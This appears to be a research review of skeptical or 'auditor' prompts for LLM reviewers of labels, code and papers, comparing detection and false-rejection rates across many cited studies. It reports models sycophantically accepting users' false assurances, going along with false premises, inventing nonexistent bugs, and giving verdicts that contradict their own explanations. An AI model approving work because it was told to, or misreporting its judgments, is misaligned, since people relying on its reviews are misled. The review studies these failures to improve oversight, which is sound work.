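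*Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) combines more of the parts. Code smells are signs of poor design in a program, and the study tested whether false assurances that the code was clean would stop models from reporting them. The auditor prompt quotes the user's assurance and adds, "Treat this as an unverified external claim." It gives the model the role of a "calibrated" auditor, defines the smell and tells the model to gather evidence using a checklist before reaching a verdict. The model then applies a rule that turns the number of signs into a severity rating. The rating is "none" if it finds no signs, so the model can report no error.

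With the false assurances, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B found 0–33% of the smells, depending on their type and the wording. With the auditor prompt, it found 35–63%. The study tested the parts of the auditor prompt only together, so it can't show which of them helped. The original assurances also told the model to answer "none", whereas the auditor prompt presented the user's words as a claim to examine. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing the order to approve the code.

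Other review prompts express doubt about the earlier reviewer without mentioning skepticism. In *Temporal Consistency for LLM Reasoning Process Error Identification* (2025), one model identifies the first faulty paragraph in a mathematical solution, or gives −1 if there is no fault, and a second model reviews that label. The second model's prompt includes the warning that the first verifier "may have made mistakes" and the instruction "Your job is to carefully check their work." This wording gives the second model permission to disagree and directs it to look for errors. But the second model also receives the first one's reasoning, which could make it more likely to give the same answer.

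Some review stages aren't adversarial. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026) uses LLMs to mark personal data in web traffic, then has a reviewer add missed values, correct wrong labels and adjust where a value begins and ends. The aim is to improve the first annotations without a second full pass. That makes sense if most of the annotations are sound, but it is a poor way to find out whether they are.

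### Skeptical people as reviewers

Research on people gives some support to the idea that a skeptical reviewer catches more errors. Beck and colleagues asked about 1,230 people six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation, and a week later had them check an AI's values for company emissions. People with less favourable views of AI missed fewer errors and, although they rejected more correct values, were more accurate overall.

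The skeptics' higher accuracy depends partly on how common errors were. Four of the seven values that counted towards the score were wrong, so a person who flagged more had more chances to be right. In a dataset where 8% of labels are wrong, the skeptics' additional false rejections would lower their accuracy much more, and their advantage could disappear or reverse.

These people were also already skeptical of AI, whereas an auditor prompt instructs the model to be skeptical. They may have checked better for some other reason, such as reading more carefully, although the result held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Beck and colleagues tried to change participants' expectations by making the first three AI values either all correct or all wrong. Participants who saw three wrong values were no better at catching later errors than those who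 saw three correct ones.

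## Do skeptical prompts find more errors, or only reject more?

A skeptical prompt can raise the error-detection rate just by making the model more willing to reject any label. To tell whether the prompt works, a team also has to measure how many more correct labels the model rejects.

### Two reviewers that catch 60% of the errors

In the earlier example, 80 of 1,000 labels were wrong, and the reviewer detected 25% of them while rejecting 4% of the correct labels. Suppose a skeptical prompt raises detection to 60%, or 48 errors. If J stays at 0.21, the false-rejection rate must rise to 39%, which means about 359 false flags instead of 37. Only 12% of all flags would be right. The prompt would add 350 flags, of which 28, or 8%, would be real errors, the same number we would expect to find by checking 350 labels at random.

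If false rejection rises only to 10%, the model flags the same 48 errors along with 92 correct labels, so 34% of its flags are right. J is then 0.50, and the model has become much better at distinguishing wrong labels from right ones.

A reviewer can also land between these two cases. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, treats suspicion as a matter of degree. Wrong labels arouse more suspicion on average than right ones, and the reviewer flags every label above its threshold. If the suspicion scores of right and wrong labels form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres is

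d′ = z(error-detection rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Moving the threshold changes both rates but not d′, so d′ measures discrimination alone. With the neutral prompt, d′ is 1.08. If the skeptical prompt only lowers the threshold, raising detection to 60% also raises false rejection to about 21%.

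| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 80) | False flags (of 920) | Flag precision | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 20 | about 37 | 35% | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| Skeptical, additional flags at random | 48 | about 359 | 12% | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Skeptical, lower threshold only | 48 | about 189 | 20% | 0.39 | 1.08 |
| Skeptical, better discrimination | 48 | 92 | 34% | 0.50 | 1.53 |

A very lenient reviewer can therefore raise its J a lot just by lowering its threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be an example. As a judge of code feedback, it had a J of 0.37, well above the typical judge's 0.21, but its rates give a d′ of 1.07, nearly identical to the typical judge's. If the bell-curve model fits these judges, Gemini was stricter but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid. Its strictness could still be useful to a team that mainly wants to avoid missing errors.

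The same thing can happen in the other direction. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* tested three open models on correct and faulty solutions to mathematics problems. An earlier round of audit and repair in the prompt lowered false alarms in all 15 combinations of model and wording. The threshold moved towards leniency every time, and the shift was statistically clear in 13 combinations, while the change in d′ was clear in none. (The test for d′ was only half as sensitive, so it could have missed a small improvement.)

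One of these models, Ministral-3-14B, had been far too strict, rejecting 69% of the correct solutions. With the earlier round in the prompt, its false-rejection rate fell by 6.5 points and its detection rate by only 1.2, so J rose from 0.28 to 0.33. One of the researchers read 50 of its false alarms and found that 41 were wrong. In one, the model wrote that "5 trees × 6 lemons/year × 10 years = 300 is correct" and still flagged the step.

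### "Verify" against "identify violations"

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* directly tests wording that tells a model to look for faults. The researchers gave eight models 435 vulnerable functions in C and C++ and 435 harmless counterparts. In the neutral prompt, they asked whether the code was safe or vulnerable. In two others, they asked the model to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" or to "identify potential violations" of the same guidelines.

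The table compares the neutral prompt with the request for violations, with J calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Neutral: detection | Neutral: false alarms | Neutral: J | Violations: detection | Violations: false alarms | Violations: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 91% | 91% | 0.00 | 97% | 99% | −0.02 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 52% | 49% | 0.03 | 68% | 64% | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% | 28% | 0.05 | 65% | 64% | 0.01 |
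| Qwen3 Coder | 39% | 38% | 0.01 | 76% | 75% | 0.01 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 82% | 83% | −0.01 | 92% | 96% | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 86% | 0.04 | 94% | 93% | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 63% | 0.10 | 92% | 92% | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 80% | 0.12 | 97% | 94% | 0.02 |

Asking for violations increased detection of vulnerable functions with every model, by 16 percentage points on average, but it increased false alarms even more, by 20 points. Asking the model to verify compliance lowered detection by 3.5 points compared with the neutral prompt, so most of the difference in detection between the two wordings came from the request for violations.

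The researchers also tried sentences about consequences. One saying that recognising safe code prevents "unnecessary delays from false alarms" cut detection by 25 points on average, while one warning that missing vulnerable code can lead to a security breach hardly changed it. The researchers suggest that models already associate security reviews with the danger of a breach, whereas the smooth running of a project gives them a new reason to call code safe. If so, telling an auditor that missed errors are harmful may add little, while telling it to flag only serious problems may greatly reduce detection.

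The study also varied the code's supposed author and an earlier verdict. Over all 48 combinations of model and wording, each additional point of detection came with 0.99 additional points of false alarms. The researchers also calculated a "utility index":

utility index = (rise in detection) − (rise in false alarms)

The index measures the gain in J over the neutral prompt, because both rises are relative to that prompt and the index considers only wordings that improve detection. The gain was positive in 14 of the 48 combinations. Among the 16 combinations with task or consequence wordings, it was positive only once, when LLaMA 3.3 gained 1.2 points from the request for violations.

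However, these models could barely tell vulnerable code from safe code to begin with. When a model's J is near zero, a prompt can change little except how often it flags code, so the near-perfect match between the two rates is partly a result of testing models with so little ability to tell the two apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are more informative because they had some ability with the neutral prompt and lost most of it when asked for violations. The prompt also limited explanations to ten words, which may have hurt models that would have done better with more reasoning. Mislabeled film reviews are much easier to detect, and a skeptical prompt might do less harm there.

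Some of the additional detections were also lucky. When told that a senior security engineer had written the code, GPT-5.2 flagged code more readily, including nine vulnerable functions that it had previously passed. It identified the real flaw in two, came close in two and was clearly wrong in five. One function could crash if two attributes had the same name, but GPT-5.2 reported a problem with a pointer that did not exist. Checking whether the model also names the right replacement label would expose some lucky flags like these.

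### Asking for reasons and repairs

An auditor prompt usually demands more than a verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested what such demands do to the verdict itself. They took over 700 programming tasks from three benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and paired a correct program with a buggy one for each. Five models then judged whether each program met its written requirement, without running it. The researchers used three prompts:

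- **Direct** asked only for yes or no.
- **Direct + Explain** also asked for a short reason.
- **Full** asked for a verdict, then an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict was no.

Jin and Chen count correct code as positive, so their "false negative" is a correct program that the model rejects. The table shows error-detection rate / false-rejection rate on HumanEval, with J in brackets.

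| Model | Direct | Direct + Explain | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% / 26% (0.71) | 100% / 59% (0.41) | 100% / 73% (0.27) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% / 26% (0.71) | 99% / 34% (0.65) | 99% / 36% (0.63) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% / 26% (0.66) | 93% / 23% (0.70) | 95% / 34% (0.60) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93% / 36% (0.57) | 85% / 31% (0.54) | 95% / 49% (0.46) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% / 57% (0.26) | 93% / 87% (0.07) | 94% / 84% (0.10) |

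The full prompt gave a lower J than the direct one for every model on all three benchmarks. The drop was largest for GPT-4o. On MBPP, the full prompt led GPT-4o to reject nearly all of the 19 buggy programs it had accepted with the direct prompt, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

Asking only for an explanation raised J in 6 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was for Mistral on MBPP, where J rose from 0.34 to 0.45 because the model became more lenient. It rejected 48% of the correct programs instead of 61%, and accepted slightly more buggy ones.

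For some models, the full prompt seems to have done little more than lower the threshold for rejecting a program. Gemini's d′ on HumanEval was 2.03 with the direct prompt and 2.01 with the full one. J fell because Gemini already missed only 9% of the buggy programs with the direct prompt, so the full prompt could catch few additional bugs, while the three quarters of correct programs that Gemini had accepted could still be wrongly rejected.

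The judges of students' code feedback had the opposite problem of approving nearly everything, so Jin and Chen's results don't predict how a demanding prompt would affect such models. The results do suggest that the same prompt could help one reviewer and make another much worse. None of the study's three prompts told the model to be skeptical, so the study measures the effect of the demands that often accompany skepticism.

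### Where the invented faults come from

Jin and Chen sorted the 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48% of them, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13% claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where "less than or equal to" belonged, and 12% were based on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so the models were mostly reporting functional errors that didn't exist.

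Asking for reasons and repairs seems to make the model respond as if the program needs repair. Boundary mistakes are common in real programs, and Jin and Chen suggest that models treat this general pattern as evidence about the program they are checking. The order of the full prompt may make this worse, because the verdict comes first and a model that answers without reasoning beforehand then has to justify it. GPT-4o did not always justify its verdict. Of its 61 self-contradictory answers, 93% rejected the program but described it as correct in the explanation.

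A separate result supports the idea that expecting to make a repair encourages flagging. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* told Qwen3.6-27B that it would have to repair the solution immediately after checking it. False alarms were about three points higher when the model had to make the repair only if it found an error than when it had to make the repair regardless. Avoiding work would have reduced flagging instead, as it seems to have done among Beck and colleagues' participants who had to enter corrections.

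The completed repair round made the models more lenient without a detectable change in d′, but merely announcing a repair to the two Qwen models produced 13 statistically clear changes in d′, all of them reductions. A team that wants a corrected label as well as a verdict therefore has some reason to request the correction separately.

Jin and Chen's own remedy uses the unnecessary repairs as evidence. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on further tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. It then decides as follows:

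- If both versions pass and behave alike, the repair was unnecessary and the filter accepts the original.
- If the original passes and the repair fails, the filter also accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the repair passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's own tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice.

On HumanEval, the filter cut the average false-rejection rate from 55% to 16%. GPT-4o's J rose from 0.29 to 0.75 in that experiment, while accepted bugs rose from none to 1.8%. The comparison overstates the filter's benefit because it uses the benchmark's tests, which reflect the same standard of correctness as the answer key. The filter also can't check most labels, such as "positive" for a film review, because they can't be run like code. A team could still apply the idea to labels with a mechanical definition, such as a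 date range or a number of words.

### Does agreeableness switch sides?

A model that approves labels because it follows the prompt's suggestions might just as easily agree that there is an error when the prompt suggests one. Arslan's supply-chain experiment tested this by accident. The auditor's original prompt said that someone had introduced a fault, which was true in the main experiment. Arslan then used the same prompt on runs with no fault, in which no agent had raised an alarm. The auditor accepted the false statement in 62% of the runs with one set of agents and 83% with the other.

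The same auditor had accused nobody in such runs when given the neutral prompt, which said that reporting no fault was a correct answer. Arslan discloses that the 62% and 83% are an artefact of the prompt and treats them as a measure of compliance. They are therefore unsuitable for estimating how often auditors invent faults, but they show how much a false premise can influence an auditor.

Telling the auditor that there was a fault didn't help it find real faults either. With GPT-4.1 mini's reports, the auditor found the origin of a real fault in 38.2% of runs with the neutral prompt and in 26.0% when told there was a fault. With Claude Haiku's reports, the wording made no difference.

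These results fit the idea that an assertion in the prompt changes what a model agrees with, but asking a model to be strict is a different kind of instruction. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced strict safety criteria with lenient ones, and four models changed between 32% and 70% of their verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe". Models changed more verdicts on ambiguous items, but they changed at least 30% even on clear ones. A judge should approve more under more lenient criteria, so this result shows that models respond to instructions about the threshold, but it doesn't show that they respond too much.

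Other findings count against the idea that models generally go along with the prompt, since some hardly react to such instructions. Before its main experiment, *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* screened five models with strongly worded requests to be strict or lenient. The request for strictness raised one Qwen model's false-alarm rate by 12.3 points, but restating the task raised it by 6.8. The rates of two Gemma models barely changed, whatever the request. This screening used only correct solutions, so it can't show whether the strict wording would also have caught more errors.

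GPT-5.2 even flagged less code when it was labeled as vulnerable in the prompt, the opposite of what a compliant model would do. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, it flagged 90% of the vulnerable functions with the neutral prompt, but 81% when the prompt included a statement that an automated analysis had marked the code "VULNERABLE". It also flagged fewer of the safe functions.

The case for redirected agreeableness is therefore fairly good when a prompt states that an error exists, but weak when the prompt only asks for a strict search, because a model that then flags more labels may just be following the instruction. The distinction matters for explaining the behaviour, but in both cases the additional flags can include many correct labels.

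### Mistakes that a better prompt leaves in place

Skepticism can help only if the model can detect that the label is wrong. When GPT-4.1 wasn't shown the existing compliance labels, it still chose most of the wrong ones. To expose those errors, a prompt has to change how the model reads the message, and a warning not to trust the label may not be enough.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measured how often better instructions correct a model's own mistakes. Nine models labelled messages from five datasets as toxic, hateful or offensive, first with a prompt that only named the category. The researchers then added the dataset's definition, some labelled examples, or both. Their "rescue rate" is the share of the initial mistakes that a fuller prompt corrects:

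rescue rate = P(correct with the fuller prompt | wrong with the short prompt)

Fuller prompts corrected 34.8% of the models' mistakes overall. The rate was lowest for Qwen-2.5-72B (27.8%) and highest for the smaller Mistral Small (44.2%). Mistakes were easiest to correct when the model had reported a confidence of 60–70%. Fuller prompts fixed about half of those, but only 21% of mistakes made with confidence above 90%.

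Casanova and colleagues also tried to correct these mistakes in three steps, adding examples, then the definition, and finally an explicit request to reconsider. The first step corrected 7.5% of the mistakes, and all three together corrected 18.7%, but only 8.5% of those the model had been confident about. The request to reconsider is the closest thing in the study to a skeptical prompt, and it came after the model had already received the examples and the definition.

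Fuller prompts also made some correct answers wrong. The dataset's own definition changed about 11% of the labels and improved accuracy by about two points. With only two possible labels, every change either fixes a mistake or creates one, so the definition fixed roughly 7 labels in every 100 and made between 4 and 5 wrong. A definition borrowed from a dataset of hateful tweets corrected 74% of Mistral Small's mistakes but made 21% of its correct answers wrong. Since Mistral Small had been right 78% of the time on average, the borrowed definition fixed about 16 labels in every 100 and introduced about 16 new errors, leaving accuracy no better.

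The borrowed definitions also shifted the models' threshold for applying the label, without any mention of strictness. With narrow definitions, which required an attack on a protected group, models applied the label 7 to 12 percentage points too rarely. With the broadest, which covered any disruptive or generally toxic behaviour, they applied it 9 to 13 points too often. An auditor prompt with a slightly wrong definition could therefore flag many correct labels, regardless of its tone.

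The models' confidence averaged between 85% and 91% whether or not the definition was the right one. This is a problem for an auditor prompt that asks for the probability of an error, because a model can be sure that a label violates a definition the annotators never used.

The models in this study labelled the messages blind, and none of the prompts told them to look for errors in someone else's work, so the rescue rate is only indirect evidence of how well models check existing labels. A skeptical prompt might do better by making a model examine evidence it had skipped, or worse by making it more suspicious without giving it new information.

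### When more detection is a real gain

Some studies report large improvements when models are told to check. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts and asked two open models to review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when told to compare the numbers in the abstract with the results and the claims about figures with the figures.

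Nearly doubling detection with such a small change is useful, and the instruction could have helped the models search better because, unlike a general warning, it told them where to look. But Alharbi tested it only on manuscripts with planted errors and didn't count false accusations. The models may have searched better, applied a lower threshold for reporting an error, or done some of both.

More detailed prompts also made judges stricter in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, apparently without making them less accurate. Accepting a wrong response accounted for 81% of the judges' mistakes with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. Accuracy was similar with both prompts and averaged 96.5% over all the judge designs.

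Whether that is an improvement depends on how many responses were wrong. Suppose 80 of 1,000 were wrong, and the judges made 35 mistakes with each prompt. The longer prompt would then raise detection from 64% to 77% and false rejection from 0.7% to 1.8%, so J would rise from 0.64 to 0.75. But d′ would hardly change, rising from 2.82 to 2.84. On these assumptions, the longer prompt gave the judges a better threshold for rejecting responses but didn't make them better at telling right responses from wrong ones.

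The best evidence for improved discrimination comes from reviews of scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, and kept a clean copy of each paper to count false accusations. They compared a prompt that only asked for a referee report with one that contained 978 lines of instructions for checking citations, mathematics, numbers and general consistency.

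With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 found 81% of the planted errors in the machine-learning papers, up from 64%. It raised 69 flags on the clean copies, down from 131, and the study's panel of AI judges and automatic checks found 9 of them clearly false, down from 12. A lower threshold for flagging can't easily explain these results, because it should also increase the number of flags on clean papers. The instructions seem to have directed the model's attention to the kinds of fault that mattered. On the astrophysics papers, detection barely changed (60.5% and 61.3%), but the share of false flags fell from 8.7% to 3.4%.

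The other models show why a single measure can mislead. Claude Opus 4.7 found 53% of the astrophysics errors with the long prompt and 37% with the short one, but the share of its flags that were false also rose, from 1.0% to 5.2%. On the machine-learning papers, that share rose for all three models that reviewed each paper in a single call, including GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 made fewer false flags in total, but it also dropped many general comments, which are rarely wrong, so false flags made up a larger share of a shorter list. The study doesn't report the share of correct passages that were flagged, so J can't be calculated from its figures.

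The long prompt also helped Claude Code, an agent that can read files and run programs. Zubeldia and colleagues changed only the prompt, keeping the same model (Claude Opus 4.7) and tools. Detection rose from 29% to 61% in astrophysics and from 34% to 73% in machine learning, and the share of false flags fell in both fields. The agent wrote and ran 21 substantial Python scripts to check the astrophysics papers' claims when given the long prompt, and none when given the short one.

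These instructions asked for particular checks and relied little on a skeptical tone. They also worked only to the extent that the agent carried them out. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers that the astrophysicists cited but never did, and it missed 73% of the errors in how they described those papers.

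## Which procedures work better than a change of attitude?

A team can build specific checks into the review as well as asking for them in the prompt. It can control what the reviewer sees and when, or reject any verdict given without evidence. These changes take more work than adding a sentence to the prompt. The evidence for them is somewhat better, though little of it comes from label checking.

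### Eight ways to present the same claims

*Trusting the Tool* compares changes of wording with changes of procedure on the same task. Models searching C and C++ functions for vulnerabilities tended to accept an analysis program's false assurances but checked its false alarms. To find a presentation that would make the models check the assurances too, Liu and Gao showed deepseek-chat the program's notes in eight ways, without changing their content. An assurance resembles an existing label in that both give the model an earlier conclusion to compare with the item, but an assurance covers only one operation in a function rather than the whole item.

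The table shows how false assurances in the notes changed the share of vulnerable functions that the model recognised. Liu and Gao tried the first four presentations on 83 functions and the last four on a separate development set.

| Presentation | What changes | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | The prompt calls the notes unverified and asks the model to quote the code before relying on one | +11 points (not significant) |
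| Reframe | "Holds here" becomes "to verify: the tool reports" | +18 points |
| Alarms only | The prompt leaves out all assurances | none |
| Provenance | The line of code that a note cites appears beside the note | none |
| Verify | A separate call checks each claim, and the auditor never sees the refuted ones | +6 points |
| Verify and show | The same, but the auditor sees the refuted claims, marked as contradicted by the code | +13 points |
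| Commit | The model gives a verdict without notes, then reads them and reconsiders | +5 points |
| Commit and verify | The same, with notes that a separate call has checked | +6 points |

Reframing is the closest of the eight to an auditor prompt, since it changes only how much trust the wording expresses in the earlier claim. In Liu and Gao's first comparison, it raised detection from 64% to 82%, with 16 functions gained and one lost. When they repeated the comparison on functions they had set aside, detection rose only from 38% to 45%. The model gained ten functions and lost five, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.30).

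False assurances had also done less harm on the second set, so there was less to recover. But luck probably inflated the first result as well, since it was the best of four, and luck doesn't carry over to new data. A team that tries several auditor prompts on one small sample and keeps the best one runs the same risk.

The failure of "provenance" is more surprising, because it put the contradiction right beside the false claim and detection still didn't improve. Leaving out all assurances didn't help either, and when the notes were true, it lowered the share of vulnerable functions the model found by 10 percentage points.

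### Checking the claims in a separate call

"Verify and show" takes the checking out of the audit:

1. The first call gives the model the function and a numbered list of the tool's claims. It doesn't ask whether the function is vulnerable.
2. For each claim, the model answers "confirmed", "refuted" or "unclear" and quotes the code that decides the matter.
3. The second call asks for a verdict on the function. Its prompt keeps the confirmed claims, marks the unclear ones, and lists the refuted ones under a heading that tells the model not to rely on them.

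The procedure doubles the number of calls, although the first call returns only a short list.

After the failed replication, Liu and Gao chose this procedure on the development set, froze it, and fixed their hypotheses before running it once on 300 new pairs of functions. With false assurances in the notes, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66%. It detected 23 functions that it had missed without the procedure, and missed six that it had detected (p = 0.002). The number of its answers that disputed a note rose from 56 to 114 out of 141. A second model, qwen-plus, went from 78% to 84% detection, but the increase was not statistically significant, and its answers disputed notes no more often than before.

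The 12-point gain is larger than the loss from false assurances, which had lowered deepseek-chat's detection on these functions by only about six points compared with true notes. A refuted assurance may work as a clue, because an auditor who learns that the code contradicts the claim "this index is checked" can see where a check is missing. That would also explain why showing the refuted claims helped more than withholding them.

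It is less certain that the procedure made the model better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. False assurances exist only for vulnerable functions, so the test measured the higher detection but not how often the model wrongly rejects true assurances. With true notes, accuracy stayed the same over 338 functions, but that figure combines vulnerable and patched functions, so a gain on one kind could hide a loss on the other.

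The separate check can also be wrong. In an earlier test of it, deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the true warnings, so the second call could receive a real problem marked as contradicted by the code. The quotations help because a person can compare the quoted line with the claim in a few seconds.

### Answering first and reading the earlier verdict afterwards

In the "commit" presentation, the model first audits the function without any notes. It then receives the notes, is told that the tool "is sometimes wrong", and must keep its verdict unless a note it has confirmed in the code gives a concrete reason to change it. Liu and Gao took the idea from research showing that people rely less on a computer's advice if they have to decide before seeing it.

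Committing first did little against false assurances, but it was the only presentation that made true notes useful. With all the true notes, accuracy rose by five points on the development set. Liu and Gao did not run the commit version on the final test set. Adding the separate check to the commit version did not provide both benefits.

The second look can also introduce errors. In a pilot with 30 pairs, deepseek-chat changed seven of its verdicts after considering the tool's concerns, and five of those changes created false alarms on patched functions. A team that uses this order should therefore save both the first answer and the final one. When checking labels, the team can treat the first answer as a blind label and compare it with the existing one, whatever the model decides later.

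### Hiding the label or telling the model to ignore it

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether an instruction can replace hiding the label. They told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier verdicts and other background details when it classified messages for compliance. In another version of the prompt, they asked it to reason step by step before deciding. The table shows the share of messages it classified correctly. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 the older model Llama's own label where Llama had been wrong, and a randomly chosen wrong label for the other messages.

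| Instruction | Llama wrong, label hidden | Llama wrong, label shown | Llama right, label hidden | Llama right, random wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 11% | 76% | 68% |
| Disregard earlier verdicts | 30% | 23% | 74% | 74% |
| Reason step by step | 37% | 23% | 68% | 63% |

With the warning, the random labels did no measurable harm. Against Llama's real mistakes, hiding the label still worked better than the warning (30% against 23%). Real mistakes probably mislead the model more than random ones do, so a team that tests a warning only on random wrong labels could overestimate how well it works.

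On a separate task, in which GPT-4.1 scored one fixed summary, the warning didn't work. Mentioning a low earlier score reduced the model's score by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. The drop was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning.

Step-by-step reasoning helped when the label was hidden. GPT-4.1 correctly labeled 34 more of the items Llama had gotten wrong, but 18 fewer of the items Llama had gotten right. In a dataset with few errors, that trade-off would lower accuracy.

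### Flagging confident disagreement

Blind relabelling produces disagreements, and a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. In 2024, Nahum and colleagues used the models' confidence to decide which disagreements deserved an expert's time. Four LLMs (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) each labelled every item with four different prompts, without seeing the existing label. For each of the 16 combinations, the researchers read off the probability p_i(y) that the model gave to each possible label y, and averaged them:

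p̄(y) = (1/16) × Σ p_i(y)

They flagged an item if the label with the highest average differed from the existing one and that average was above a chosen threshold. Two experts judged all the disagreements, including those below the threshold, without seeing either label. The share of errors among the disagreements in the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Dataset | Models disagree with the label | Label is wrong | Disagreements that are real errors |
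|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

In three of the four datasets, the existing label was right in most cases where the models disagreed with it. But when the models' average probability for another label was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the existing labels were wrong. A higher threshold produces fewer flags but misses errors about which the models are less sure, so a team can choose a threshold based on how many flags its experts have time to check. Larger groups of models and prompts also found errors more reliably than smaller ones.

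The experts, two of the researchers, agreed on only 76% of the items before discussing them and on 93% afterwards. Some of these labels were hard to settle even for people who knew the guidelines well.

Nahum and colleagues also tried correcting training data without human review. They switched the labels that the models most confidently disagreed with, and a small model trained on the result improved by up to 4%. Switching random labels did not produce a similar gain.

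### When most of the models agree on the wrong answer

Even when newer models disagree with a label, the disagreement isn't always trustworthy. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, the cybersecurity audit, flagged a question when at least half of the models agreed on an answer other than the official one. It covered 48,662 questions and ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and produced 1,140 flags. GPT-5.4 checked 998 of them against vulnerability databases, technical standards and similar sources.

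| Result of the check | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer wrong | 238 | 23.8% |
| Official answer right | 653 | 65.4% |
| Official answer and majority answer both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Unclear | 91 | 9.1% |

People reviewed 50 of these results and confirmed 46. Of the other four, two were mistakes by GPT-5.4 and two could not be settled from the sources it cited.

Some of the errors are indisputable. One question asked for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The official answer was 60 bytes, but the standard defines the length as header plus data, which gives 52, the answer most of the models chose. Other errors depend on judgement. The US vulnerability database lists two severity assessments for one software flaw, and the models' answer matched a different one from the official answer. GPT-5.4 counted the official answer as wrong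 because the description of the flaw mentioned only a loss of service.

The models' majority was therefore wrong far more often than Nahum and colleagues' most confident group. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and a vote count ignores each model's confidence. About 70% of the flags came from a single benchmark, AthenaBench. Still, the audit shows why agreement among models can't establish whether a label is correct. GPT-5.4 had been one of the ten models, but when it had to consult sources, it agreed with the official answer in about two-thirds of the cases. This second check left 345 of the 998 flags for people to review.

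### Shared mistakes

How well blind relabelling works depends on the model's accuracy and on whether it makes the same mistakes as the annotators. If there are two labels and the model's mistakes are independent of the annotators', a model that is right with probability a has a J of a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1. A model that classifies 90% of film reviews correctly would have a J of 0.80. In the earlier example of 1,000 labels with 80 errors, it would flag 72 of the wrong labels and 92 of the correct ones, so 44% of its flags would be right. It would do far better than any of the reviewers in that example, without any skeptical wording in the prompt.

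On the compliance messages, hiding the label removed its influence, but GPT-4.1 still detected errors poorly because it made many of the same mistakes as the original labeler. With the label hidden and no further instruction, it chose a different label for 34% of the items with wrong labels and 24% of those with correct ones, a J of about 0.10. A team in this position needs a better definition of the labels, more information about each item, or a reviewer that makes different mistakes.

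Leaving a label out of the prompt may not hide it from the model, because many benchmarks are public and the model may have learned their labels in training. Nahum and colleagues point out that a model that had memorised a dataset would tend to repeat its errors, so blind relabelling would find fewer of them.

### Describing the item before comparing it with the claim

A reviewer can also work blind without choosing a label. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on statements about an animated film, each citing a moment in it. The first version showed a small vision model the frame and the statement and asked, "Does the image support this claim?" The model approved all 40 statements, including one about a blue car, though the film has no car. Its reasons mostly repeated the statement.

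Kumar then had the same model describe the frame without seeing the statement, and asked a second language model whether the description supported the statement. The second model rejected all 40 statements when the prompt was strict and none when the prompt allowed paraphrases. J was 0 in both cases.

The third version kept the blind descriptions but replaced the second model with a small classifier trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier flagged none of the 19 statements that answered ordinary factual questions. Of the 14 that answered questions with a false premise, such as what the dragon does, it flagged 11. The other three were evasive but true.

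This experiment used only one film and small models of two to three billion parameters, and the paper's figures don't all agree. One table gives the classifier's overall flag rate as 68%, but these counts, plus one flag among seven other statements, give 30%. A stronger vision model might have rejected the blue car when asked directly. Still, the result fits the findings on code, where the model could refute most false claims once the request separated checking from judging.

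### A case for showing the label

Brunello and colleagues' work on logic formulas is the best evidence against always hiding the label. The pipeline that showed the LLM the existing formula did better than the one that discarded it and had the LLM write a new one, even though about 42% of the formulas in their two datasets were wrong.

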